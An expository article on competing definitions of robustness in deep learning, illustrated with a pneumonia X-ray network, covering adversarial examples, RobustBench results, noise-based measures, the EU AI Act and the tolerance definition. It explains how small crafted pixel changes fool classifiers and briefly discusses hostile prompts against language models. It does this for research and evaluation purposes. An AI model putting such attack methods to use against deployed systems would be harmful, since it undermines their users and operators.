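# Robustness of deep learning models: competing definitions, and how to state and test a claim

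## What is being called robust, and where the word comes from

In deep learning research, robustness is the stability of some feature of a model, most often its accuracy, when something about its input, its surroundings or the way it was made changes. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers for tasks such as labeling photographs, translating text and reading medical scans. Researchers agree that robustness is desirable but disagree about which feature has to stay stable and under which changes. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) analyzed 560 papers on the subject and found the notion ill-defined, with each subfield approaching it differently.

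### A network that reads chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital builds a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The input is the image, a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The output is a number between 0 and 1, which the staff read as the probability of pneumonia. The system reports the disease when this number is above 0.5. The network computes the output through a long chain of simple calculations, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The number of layers, their types and the connections between them make up the network's architecture. Engineers choose the architecture, and training sets the weights.

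For training the engineers collect, say, 50,000 X-rays with a radiologist's verdict on each. These are the training data. The weights start at random values, and a loss function puts a number on how bad the resulting outputs are. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct verdict, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.30. A program called the optimizer then moves every weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

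*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the learning rate, a small step size that the engineers set beforehand. The optimizer repeats this many thousands of times. The training regimen is everything that determines how the process runs: the data, their order, the optimizer, settings such as *η*, and the random seed. The seed is a number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it determines the starting weights and the shuffling of the images. Changing only the seed generally leads to different final weights.

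The engineers hold back some labeled images, the test data, to measure the network's accuracy, which is the share of those images it gets right. Accuracy is coarser than loss. If the output for a sick patient falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss rises but the accuracy stays the same.

Fraunhofer HHI's *Robustness* (2019), a discussion paper for an International Telecommunication Union group on AI in health, divides the life of a medical AI system into four steps: definition, training, validation and deployment on real patients. Validation uses test data from the same distribution as the training data. A distribution is how often each kind of case turns up (how many patients are elderly, how many have pneumonia, how bright the scanner makes its images). The distribution may differ in deployment, which is called distribution shift. The paper attributes failures in deployment to a changed environment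 or to a gap in the original requirements. For example, the engineers may have asked only for high overall accuracy and never checked whether the network does as well for women as for men.

### Four statements about one network

Someone who calls the X-ray network robust might mean any of the following.

1. The network keeps its accuracy in another hospital.
2. No small change of pixels flips its answer.
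3. Retraining with another seed gives the same accuracy.
4. Its explanations stay the same when the image is slightly brighter.

All four statements concern the same network, but some can be true while others are false. If its accuracy is 92 percent at home and 91 percent across town, most people would accept the first statement as true. The second is still false if a researcher who knows the weights can compute, for most images, a change too faint for a radiologist to notice that switches the output from "pneumonia" to "clear." An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. If retraining from a new seed gives 92 percent again, the third statement is true, although the two networks may disagree about individual patients. If each is wrong on 8 percent of patients and they share no errors, they disagree on 16 percent.

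The explanation in the fourth statement is often a heat map that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. This explanation can change even when the prediction is stable. For example, brightening the image by 2 percent may leave the output at 0.97 but move the marked region from the lower left lung to the collarbone.

The second statement can also hold when the first fails. A network that reports "clear" for every image is useless, but no change of pixels can flip its answer, so the second statement holds without exception. The first fails badly, because the network is right 92 percent of the time in a hospital where 8 percent of patients have pneumonia, but only 70 percent of the time in one where 30 percent have it.

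Tocchetti and colleagues report a general definition of robustness from the literature, as the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters, which in a neural network are chiefly the weights. This definition is not much use here, because only the third statement is about changed weights, and those changes are not miscalculations.

### The word in statistics

Stigler (2010) credits the statistician George Box with the term, and John Tukey and Peter Huber with making robustness a field of its own. In 1953, Box wrote about the routine precaution of testing whether several groups had equal variance before comparing their averages. He showed how badly such tests can react to data that do not follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. He compared the precaution to putting to sea in a rowing boat to find out whether conditions were calm enough for an ocean liner.

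Even a small percentage of outlying data can make classical procedures such as the average arbitrarily bad, according to *Robust statistics* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. For example, if five patients have temperatures of 36.6, 36.8, 36.9, 37.1 and 37.3 degrees, their average is 36.94. If a nurse misplaces a decimal point and enters the last temperature as 373, the average jumps to 104.08, but the median, the middle value, stays at 36.9.

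Huber described robustness as "insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions", a property the median has and the average lacks. Cook, in *Robust statistics*, lists three demands Huber made of a method: it should be close to optimal if the assumptions hold, lose only a little if they are slightly off, and avoid catastrophe if they are somewhat further off. The first demand is needed because protection against deviations reduces precision when the assumptions hold. On perfectly normal data, the median needs about 57 percent more observations than the average to reach the same precision. The other two demands tie the acceptable loss to the size of the deviation, so whether a method counted as robust already depended on how large a deviation was considered and how much loss was acceptable. Even within statistics the word had no single meaning, and Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture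 Robust Statistics*, reviewed several possible concepts of robustness.

Fraunhofer HHI considers Huber's definition too narrow for deep learning because often nobody knows which assumptions a deep learning system rests on. A statistician can write down "the errors are normal" and then ask what happens if they are not, but no comparable statement is available for the X-ray network. Fraunhofer HHI's working definition instead requires that a system make no gross, unexpected errors under slight changes of its environment, or at least handle them benignly, for instance by alerting a human operator. Under this definition, a network that stops and calls a radiologist when it meets an unfamiliar kind of image could count as robust even though it no longer delivers a diagnosis.

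### Robustness analysis in the philosophy of science

The other older use began in biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, noted that every workable model of a population contains artificial simplifications, so one can always doubt whether a result comes from the essentials of the model or from the simplifying details. He proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, an idea he summed up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". When such models lead to similar results, the result is what he called a "robust theorem".

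One of Levins's robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to live under a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct kinds of environment, then from one with a continuous range of environments. In both, he worked out what would be optimal and ignored genetics, so he added a third model with a single gene in two variants. All three models gave the same main result.

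His counterexample is just as instructive. The standard logistic equation for population growth is

d*x*/d*t* = *r**x*(*K* − *x*)/*K*

where *x* is the size of the population, *r* its intrinsic rate of increase and *K* the number that the environment can carry. Levins took up the proposition that a high *r* leads to a smaller average population, which he said one can derive from this equation. He put the result down to a side effect of the formula: a high *r* speeds up growth when the population is below *K* and also speeds up the crash when it is above, and nobody who defined *r* had the second effect in mind. Add a term −*px* for losses to predators and the result can reverse: with *K* held fixed, the population now settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), which rises with *r*. Levins called the theorem interesting but fragile, and said that biologists could not assert it as a fact.

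Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea well beyond models, to objects detected through different senses, effects produced by different experimental procedures, results derived from different assumptions, and rankings of a group of subjects by different tests. In each case the researcher analyzes several independent ways of reaching a result, looks for what stays the same across them, determines how far and under what conditions it does so, and explains where it fails to.

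Independence matters because it makes it less likely that every derivation fails at once. If each of *m* independent derivations fails with probability *p*₀, all of them fail together with probability *p*₀^*m*. With three derivations that are each wrong one time in ten, the result has no sound support one time in a thousand. But if the same unnoticed mistake would make all three fail, the probability stays near one in ten, however many more derivations of the same sort are added. Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for cases like this, where researchers presume independence on weak evidence and turn out to be wrong.

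Michael Weisberg turned the practice into a procedure. The modeler first gathers a sufficiently diverse group of models and checks whether they all predict a common result, the robust property. The modeler then looks for the shared structure that produces this result, and interprets the shared mathematics as a claim about causes in the world. This yields a conditional statement that, other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the robust property will occur. Climate models, a standard example, differ in many respects, but a great many of them include greenhouse gases as a cause of warming. Philosophers have taken this as support for the claim that the gases have a causal role in the real climate.

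Scholars disagree about whether agreement among models is evidence at all. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that robustness analysis amounts to confirmation without observation and works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg (2006) replied in *Robustness Analysis* that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct empirical evidence, and that this becomes apparent once their conditional structure is clear.

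### One network, many conditions

Levins and Weisberg use models as instruments and call a result about nature robust. Deep learning inherited the word but usually applies it to a single trained network, and testers vary the data they feed it. They seldom take Weisberg's second step, the search for a common core, partly because millions of weights are very hard to interpret and partly because users mainly want good predictions, whether or not the weights correspond to any causes. Engineers who have several good networks for one task tend to combine their outputs to gain accuracy, and rarely study what the networks have in common.

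Retraining with new seeds comes closest to the older practice because it compares several models, but Wimsatt's warning applies to it. Ten versions of the X-ray network, all trained on images from one hospital, may all have learned to rely on a metal marker that staff there place beside bedridden patients. If so, their accuracy on that hospital's test data matches because they all make the same mistake.

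In both traditions, a claim that a network is "robust" is incomplete until it specifies five things. The first is the robustness target, which is what has to stay stable. The claim must also say which changes the target should still respond to (a network should change its answer if the patient falls ill). The second is the robustness modifier, which is what changes. It may be the input, the test conditions (how someone examines the finished network), the architecture or the training regimen. The third is the modifier domain, the range of changes the claim covers. The fourth is the distance function, which measures how far the target has moved, and the fifth is the target tolerance, the largest movement that still counts as stable. The four statements about the X-ray network specify the target and the modifier but leave most of the rest open.

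| Statement | Robustness target | Robustness modifier | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its accuracy in another hospital | Accuracy | Deployment data | Which hospitals, and how large a drop is acceptable |
| No small change of pixels flips its answer | Single predictions | Input | How small, and on which images |
| Same accuracy after retraining | Accuracy | Random seed | How many seeds, and how close counts as "the same" |
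| Same explanations for a brighter image | Explanations | Input | How much brighter, and how to compare two heat maps |

A complete version of the first statement might read: "With its present weights, the network's accuracy on X-rays from each of six named hospitals, taken with the scanners now in use there, is at most two percentage points below the 92 percent it reaches at its home hospital." Accuracy is the target, the deployment data are the modifier, and the six hospitals with their present scanners are the domain. The distance is the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and the tolerance is two points.

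## The adversarial definition and its limits

When researchers call a network robust without specifying a definition, they often mean the second statement about the X-ray network, that no small change to the pixels flips its answer. This adversarial definition is the most mathematically precise of those in use, and researchers have worked on it for more than ten years.

### One input and the set around it

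Write *x* for an input, *h*(*x*) for the label that the network gives it, and *y* for the correct label. The definition begins with a perturbation set *U*(*x*), the collection of altered inputs that an adversary may put in place of *x*. It usually contains everything within some distance *δ* of *x*. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call a model locally robust at *x* if

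*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *δ*

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the size of the change. The target here is a single prediction, the modifier is the input, the domain is *U*(*x*) and the tolerance is zero. This makes the condition one instance of the wider tolerance definition that Freiesleben and Grote propose.

The correct label *y* appears nowhere in the condition. This is why the useless network that reports "clear" for every image passes the test everywhere. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, compare the output with the correct label instead. Their ordinary loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the adversarial loss is the largest value it reaches anywhere in the set:

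ℓ*ᵁ*(*h*, *x*, *y*) = max over *z* in *U*(*x*) of ℓ(*h*, *z*, *y*)

The adversarial loss is 1 if the network misclassifies even one *z* in the image's perturbation set. That set normally includes the unaltered image, so an image that the network misclassifies without any perturbation also counts as a failure. Robust accuracy is the share of test images with an adversarial loss of 0.

The two versions can give different figures. Suppose the network labels 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, and 70 of those 90 labels stay the same under every allowed change, as do 6 of the 10 wrong labels. Then the output stays unchanged for 76 percent of the images but stays correct for only 70 percent.

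The correct-output version also has a problem, because it holds *y* fixed for every image in the set. If *U*(*x*) is large enough for an adversary to remove the shadow on a lung, "clear" is the correct output for the altered image, but the formula still counts it as an error.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most work measures the change *d* = *x*′ − *x* with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number:

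‖*d*‖₂ = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²)

‖*d*‖∞ = the largest of |*d*₁|, |*d*₂|, …, |*d*ₙ|

The choice of norm affects which changes to an image are allowed. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.06 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.06 and an L2 norm of about 1.90. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows the small change to every pixel but not the large change to one pixel, while an L2 limit of 1 does the opposite.

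### From one input to all inputs

No useful classifier can be locally robust at every possible input, although a user would like such a guarantee for every X-ray the network may see. If we gradually fade an image that the network labels "pneumonia" into one that it labels "clear", the label switches somewhere along the way. Two images on either side of that switch can be arbitrarily close together.

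There are several ways to weaken the requirement that neighboring inputs receive the same output. Zhang and colleagues let the outputs differ by up to a small amount *ε*. This suits a numerical output such as the probability of pneumonia, but a drop from 0.501 to 0.499 still changes the diagnosis if the cutoff is 0.5. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the requirement only to inputs on which the network's confidence reaches a threshold, and searches for the lowest threshold at which the requirement holds. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer meaning "too close to call". Neighboring inputs may not receive different diagnoses, but either may receive the extra answer. A network that gives every input the extra answer meets this requirement, so the result means little without an accuracy figure.

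*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness, so readers who see a model called "globally robust" have to check which definition the writer means. Robust accuracy averages local results over the test images and gives no guarantee for other images, so it is not a global property under any of these definitions.

### How small changes add up

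The adversarial definition grew out of an unexpected finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had expected a good image classifier to be robust to tiny changes because "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". They searched for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network mislabel an image. For every network and every image they tried, they found such a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

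In one comparison, Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changes chosen to cause errors, with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0 percent. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent. Images made to fool one network also caused errors in others, at rates between 2 and 87 percent depending on the pair, so the weakness was not specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit.

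Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation that needs only addition. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the products to get a score. A positive score means "pneumonia" and a negative score means "clear". One image scores 0.5.

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and its answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. An adversary who knows the weights lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.06 and raises each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change takes 0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006 off the score, so all 1,000 take off 0.6. This lowers a score of 0.5 to −0.1 and flips the answer. In general, this attack lowers the score by *εmn*, where *ε* is the change per input,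 *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs.

Now let a coin decide the direction for each input, with the size still at 0.06. Most of the changes cancel. The score moves by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

0.0006 × √1000 ≈ 0.019

Flipping the prediction requires a drop of more than 0.5, which is about 26 standard deviations. At least 917 of the 1,000 coins would have to land on the harmful side, which has a probability below one in 10¹⁵⁰.

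The worst-case change grows with the number of inputs, *n*, while the typical random change grows only with √*n*. With 1,000 inputs, the worst-case change is about 32 times the typical random one, and with a million inputs it is 1,000 times.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. To test the idea, they moved every pixel a fixed amount in whichever direction would raise the loss. On MNIST, with a step of 0.25, a network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training on such images as well, now known as adversarial training, cut the error on them to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86.2 percent with one kind of noise and 90.4 percent with another. This agrees with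 the arithmetic of the linear case, since training on noise whose effects cancel out does almost nothing to protect a network against changes in the worst direction.

### A goal for training and a league table

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the definition into a goal for training:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *d* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*) ]

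Here *θ* stands for the weights, *L* for the training loss, *S* for the set of allowed changes and E for the average over the data. The engineer chooses the weights that minimize the average loss when the adversary makes the most damaging allowed change to each input. If the expression is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the network, whatever method the adversary uses.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss. For a handful of images, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher losses might exist.

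Their test image set CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, became a standard one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models on it by their accuracy under a fixed battery of attacks. The main table allows an L-infinity change of 8/255, so each color value may move by 8 of its 255 steps, about 3 percent of the range. In a copy from April 2026 the table includes these models:

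| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Small network with a proven bound (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June, though higher results may exist outside the table. Even this network makes mistakes on more than a quarter of these small photographs, either on the original image or after a change of 3 percent per color value.

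The figures are also upper bounds, because a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, and a better attack can only lower the score. One 2024 model first scored 75.28 percent, which would have ranked it first, but a test adapted to its design lowered the score to 73.10 percent. Another model's score fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent.

Models that are robust in this sense are usually less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust models were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model for each task, depending on the task and the allowed change. That comparison favors the ordinary models, because many of them have stronger architectures. Where Bunzel could match the architecture exactly, the average gap was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

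### Why language models do not fit well

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) begins with altered images and ends with large language models, where a hostile user writes prompts meant to make the model produce objectionable content. Much of the definition used for images does not apply to language models, although both settings are called adversarial.

Adversarial images are altered copies of an original, but an attacker can write a hostile prompt from scratch at any length, so there may be no original *x* around which to define the set *U*(*x*). The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding the single word "not" to an instruction reverses the request, while rewording the whole instruction can leave its meaning unchanged.

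The output is also harder to specify for a language model. A classifier has one correct label per image, but a language model can answer a question acceptably in thousands of ways, so requiring an unchanged output is too strict. Requiring a correct output means relying on a judge to decide what is acceptable, and the judge can be wrong. The worst-case claim, namely that no prompt in a stated collection leads to an unacceptable answer, remains usable, but whoever makes it has to describe that collection without a norm.

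### What speaks for the definition

For image classifiers, the definition leaves little doubt about what counts as a failure. Once two laboratories agree on the weights, test images, norm and perturbation limit, either can refute a claim of local robustness by producing one altered image, which the other can check in a second.

Engineers can sometimes prove the claim without trying any attacks. The 1,000 weights of the linear classifier above have a total size of 10, so a change of up to *ε* per input moves the score by at most 10*ε*. If the score is 0.5, no change below 0.05 per input can flip the answer. Proofs for deep networks need much more complex methods. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* quotes a definition under which a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily obtain, for any input, a guarantee that the prediction stays constant in some set around that input.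 The small network in the table has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent, only 0.4 points below its accuracy under attack, so the proof and the attacks together leave about 0.4 percent of the images undecided. But the network labels fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly.

The best argument for a worst-case definition comes from security. In the linear example, a random change had a probability below one in 10¹⁵⁰ of flipping the prediction, but that gives no protection against an attacker who can work out the harmful direction. Attackers don't choose changes at random, so an average over random changes doesn't measure how well a model resists them. Mądry and colleagues also wanted protection against a whole class of attacks, including those nobody has invented yet, and a maximum over a set of changes expresses that requirement.

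The guarantee covers only changes inside the set, however, and the choice of where the set ends is partly subjective. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a principled criterion, that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the sensor to record. For 8-bit images, that means changes of less than 1/255 of the pixel range, well below the 8/255 that RobustBench allows. Ashtiani and colleagues admit that researchers choose the set "somewhat arbitrarily". They propose judging a learning method at radius *r* against the best result achievable at a slightly larger radius, (1 + *γ*)*r*. They call *γ* a tolerance, but it describes the size of the domain, not how far the target may move.

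### Why it does not measure everyday reliability

Most X-ray networks will receive few adversarial images but many affected by detector noise, slight patient rotation or badly set exposure. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, ask how likely such accidental changes are to alter a prediction. They start with a probability distribution over the changes that may happen to a particular input. They define robustness for that input as 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability that a change drawn from this distribution gives a different label. They argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which some researchers had proposed as a general robustness score, cannot replace this measure.

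One reason is the shape of the decision boundary, the line or surface where the label switches. Suppose a classifier has only two inputs, so that each case is a point on a plane, and random noise moves each point with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. Point A is at a distance of 1 from a straight boundary, and the noise moves it across in 2.3 percent of cases. Point B is at the center of a circular region with a radius of 1.2, and the noise moves it out of that region, which changes its label, in 5.6 percent of cases. Point B is farther from its nearest adversarial example but more than twice as likely to change label, because a long enough move in any direction takes it across the boundary.

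The direction of the noise matters too. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 horizontally but only 0.1 vertically, and two points each lie at a distance of 1 from a straight boundary. If the boundary is to the side of the point, the label flips in 2.3 percent of cases. If it is directly above, the label almost never flips. Scher and Trügler concede that the objection about the boundary's shape does not apply to linear classifiers, whose boundaries are straight, but the objection about the noise's direction does.

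One experiment compared the two measures on a small dataset of iris flowers and on one of radar readings with 32 numerical inputs, using 10,000 random changes for each test case. The measures ranked some cases in a different order, which confirms that they are different quantities. The experiment cannot show how much they differ in practice, because the noise was chosen for illustration and not taken from a real application.

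The noise-based measure also has limits. Someone who knows the application has to describe the noise, and the iris results changed under a different assumed noise pattern. Simple sampling also becomes impractical with many input variables, because no feasible number of samples covers the space around an image with thousands of pixels. The adversarial definition at least has search methods that work at that size.

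Despite this criticism, adversarial robustness still limits the risk from accidental changes. If no change in *U*(*x*) alters the prediction, then the probability that an accidental change alters it is at most the probability that the change falls outside *U*(*x*). A hospital whose scanner noise almost always stays within the set could use adversarial robustness as a safe but demanding guarantee. But many ordinary changes fall far outside the set. Brightening an image by 5 percent of the range moves every pixel by 0.05, which exceeds 8/255, or about 0.031. Failing the adversarial test also does not imply a high risk from accidental changes. The linear classifier fails the test at 0.06, yet random changes of that size are very unlikely to alter its prediction.

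### Errors and attacks in European law

The European Union's AI Act separates ordinary errors and faults from deliberate attacks, which the adversarial definition tends to combine. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under robustness, they must cope as well as possible with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for instance by using backups. Inputs designed to make a model err come under cybersecurity, along with attempts to tamper with the training data.

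The cause of a change to the input therefore decides whether it is a matter of robustness or cybersecurity. If a network misreads an X-ray because a worn detector left a faint stripe across it, that is a matter of robustness, but if a fraudster added the same stripe to obtain an insurance payment, it is a matter of cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues instead count adversarial robustness as a kind of robustness, and low robustness as one of several causes of insecurity, along with model theft.

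The requirements of Article 15 do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system type. Once they apply, a manufacturer who can show only high robust accuracy will have addressed part of the cybersecurity requirement, but will still have to show what the network does when the detector wears out.

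## Wider definitions based on insensitivity and tolerance

A network that passes every adversarial test can still lose accuracy in a new hospital, after retraining, or when an engineer updates the software it runs on. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several definitions broad enough to cover such cases. The definitions differ in what may change, what must stay stable, and whether the result is a score or a yes or no.

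### Five proposals in order of date

Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial robustness as a popular special case of a broader property, which they took over from software engineering. The glossary of the IEEE, an association of engineers, defines robustness as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. To apply this to machine learning, Zhang and colleagues write *E*(*S*) for the correctness of a system *S*, meaning the probability that it gets a new case right. They write *δ*(*S*) for the same system after a perturbation of one of its components, so *δ* here is the perturbation itself and not a limit on its size. Robustness is then a measurement of the difference:

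*r* = *E*(*S*) − *E*(*δ*(*S*))

The components are the data, the learning program (the code that developers write to build and check the model) and the framework (the library, such as PyTorch, that supplies ready-made algorithms). If the X-ray network is right for 92 percent of new patients, and for 89 percent after the engineers retrain it with a newer version of the library, then *r* is 0.03. A larger *r* means a less robust system, but the definition sets no limit above which a system stops being robust.

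Because *r* compares two totals, changes can cancel out. Suppose faint noise in 100 images turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. Then *r* is 0, but ten patients receive a different diagnosis and ten images fail the test of local robustness. So, strictly speaking, local robustness is not a special case of this formula, although Zhang and colleagues put it under the same heading.

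Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, kept correctness out of the definition altogether. They postulate that robustness is independent of accuracy, so a classifier that gives every input the same label is always maximally robust. Their framework covers only classifiers and only changes to the input. It starts from a rule *Q* that assigns to each input *x* a probability distribution over altered inputs *x*′. The basic measure is the probability that the label survives the change:

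*ρ*(*x*) = *Q*( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *x* )

where *f* is the classifier. This is the same quantity as the 1 − *P* of Scher and Trügler. An engineer can average it over all patients, or count only the images for which it equals 1, which under mild conditions brings back the adversarial definition.

We can use accuracy on the original images to find a lower bound on accuracy on the altered ones. Suppose the network is right for 92 percent of the original images, and the changes alter the correct diagnosis in 1 percent of cases and the network's answer in 5 percent. Even if no image falls into both groups, accuracy on the altered images is at least 92 − 1 − 5 = 86 percent.

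Neither of these definitions covers explanations. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) sought one definition of robustness for every use of the word in machine learning, and they noted that the word is missing from the indexes of three influential textbooks. The failures they had in mind vary widely. In a field study in Thailand, a network that diagnoses diabetic eye disease could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. A colored patch in the scene paralyzed a vision system for self-driving cars. A model that estimated loan applicants' default risk treated demographic groups fairly at first, but came to disadvantage marginalized applicants after more privileged applicants learned to game it.

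They propose the tolerance definition, under which a robustness target is robust to a robustness modifier if the relevant interventions on the modifier, within its domain, change the target by no more than the target tolerance.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, adopted this definition but narrowed it by fixing the target as predictive performance and the modifier as the input data. They call a deployed model robust if variations from a specified domain "do not degrade the model's predictive performance below the permitted tolerance level". They discuss retraining with new seeds under reproducibility, which they treat as an indicator of whether an engineering process can produce a robust model.

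Florian Boge, Michael Krämer and Christian Zeitnitz define robustness as the insensitivity of a deep learning model to certain kinds of changes in input, architecture and overall design, or even in training regimen and test conditions, with the details depending on context. Their motive was that networks built to detect anomalies must stay sensitive to subtle changes in the input. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) reports the definition from a manuscript by the three. TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications* lists what appears to be the published version, a 2026 article by the same three in *Erkenntnis* on deep learning in high-energy physics and the conflict between model-independence and robustness.

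| Definition | Robustness target | Robustness modifier | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correctness | Data, learning program or framework | A signed difference, without a tolerance |
| Tibo and colleagues | Predicted label | Input | A probability or score |
| Freiesleben and Grote | Any part of the pipeline | Any earlier part of the pipeline | Yes or no, for a stated domain and tolerance |
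| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Predictive performance | Input data | Yes or no, and only degradation counts |
| Boge, Krämer and Zeitnitz | The model, not further specified | Input, architecture, overall design, training regimen or test conditions | Insensitivity, with the details left to context |

### The parts of the tolerance definition

Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a multi-place concept because it relates a target to a modifier, whereas in everyday speech people call a coffee machine robust without saying what it is robust to.

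The relation is also causal. Freiesleben and Grote use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if manipulating the first would change the second. Nobody has to carry out the manipulation, so the X-ray network can be robust to a scanner that the hospital never buys, as long as its accuracy would hold up with that scanner.

Robustness usually holds only over a limited range of changes, because a target is rarely stable under every possible change. If no intervention on the modifier could change the target, the modifier isn't one of its causes and robustness is trivial. The X-ray network's accuracy is trivially robust to the color of the hospital's letterhead. Exposure, by contrast, can affect the diagnosis. Slight overexposure may leave it intact, but a completely white image is unreadable, so a claim about robustness to exposure has to include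 a limit.

Finally, the definition includes a tolerance for how much the target may change, since few applications need it to stay exactly the same. A higher tolerance makes robustness easier to achieve. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

### The formula

In a footnote, Freiesleben and Grote also state the definition in mathematical form. The target *T* is robust to the modifier *M* in the domain *D_M* with tolerance *α_T* if and only if

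for all *m* in *D_M*: *d_T*( *T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*) ) ≤ *α_T*

The target *T* and the modifier *M* are random variables, meaning their values can vary by chance. *D_M* is the set of modifier values that the claim covers, and *m* is any value in it. *T* | do(*M* = *m*) is the target after someone sets the modifier to *m*. The function *d_T* measures the distance between the target before and after this intervention, and *α_T* is a number that is at least zero. Because the inequality must hold for every *m* in *D_M*, a single value that violates it refutes the claim.

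The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, distinguishes setting a value from observing it, which can make a large difference. Suppose the X-ray network is right for 95 percent of patients who can walk and 80 percent of bedridden patients, whichever scanner the staff use. If 80 percent of patients can walk, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92 percent. If the staff use a portable scanner only for bedridden patients, accuracy on its images in the hospital's records is 80 percent, 12 points below the overall figure, and a reader might blame the scanner.

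Under the intervention do(scanner = portable), the staff use the portable scanner for everyone, while the mix of patients stays the same. Accuracy stays at 92 percent and the distance is zero. The network is robust to the change of scanner, but its accuracy depends on how many patients are bedridden.

If *T* is a random variable, it is unclear whether the inequality must hold for each sample of images or only for long-run accuracy. For a network with a true accuracy of 92 percent, accuracy measured on samples of 200 images has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With a tolerance of two points, the network would often fail by chance alone, so the long-run reading is more sensible.

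### Why the modifier has to come first

Freiesleben and Grote describe model development as a pipeline. Developers first decide what to predict, from which measurements and with which loss function. They then collect and prepare the data, train several models, select one and deploy it, at which point users may also want explanations. In principle, anything in this pipeline can be a target or a modifier, but the modifier must precede the target. Otherwise, intervening on the modifier could never affect the target, and any claim that the target is robust to the modifier would be trivially true.

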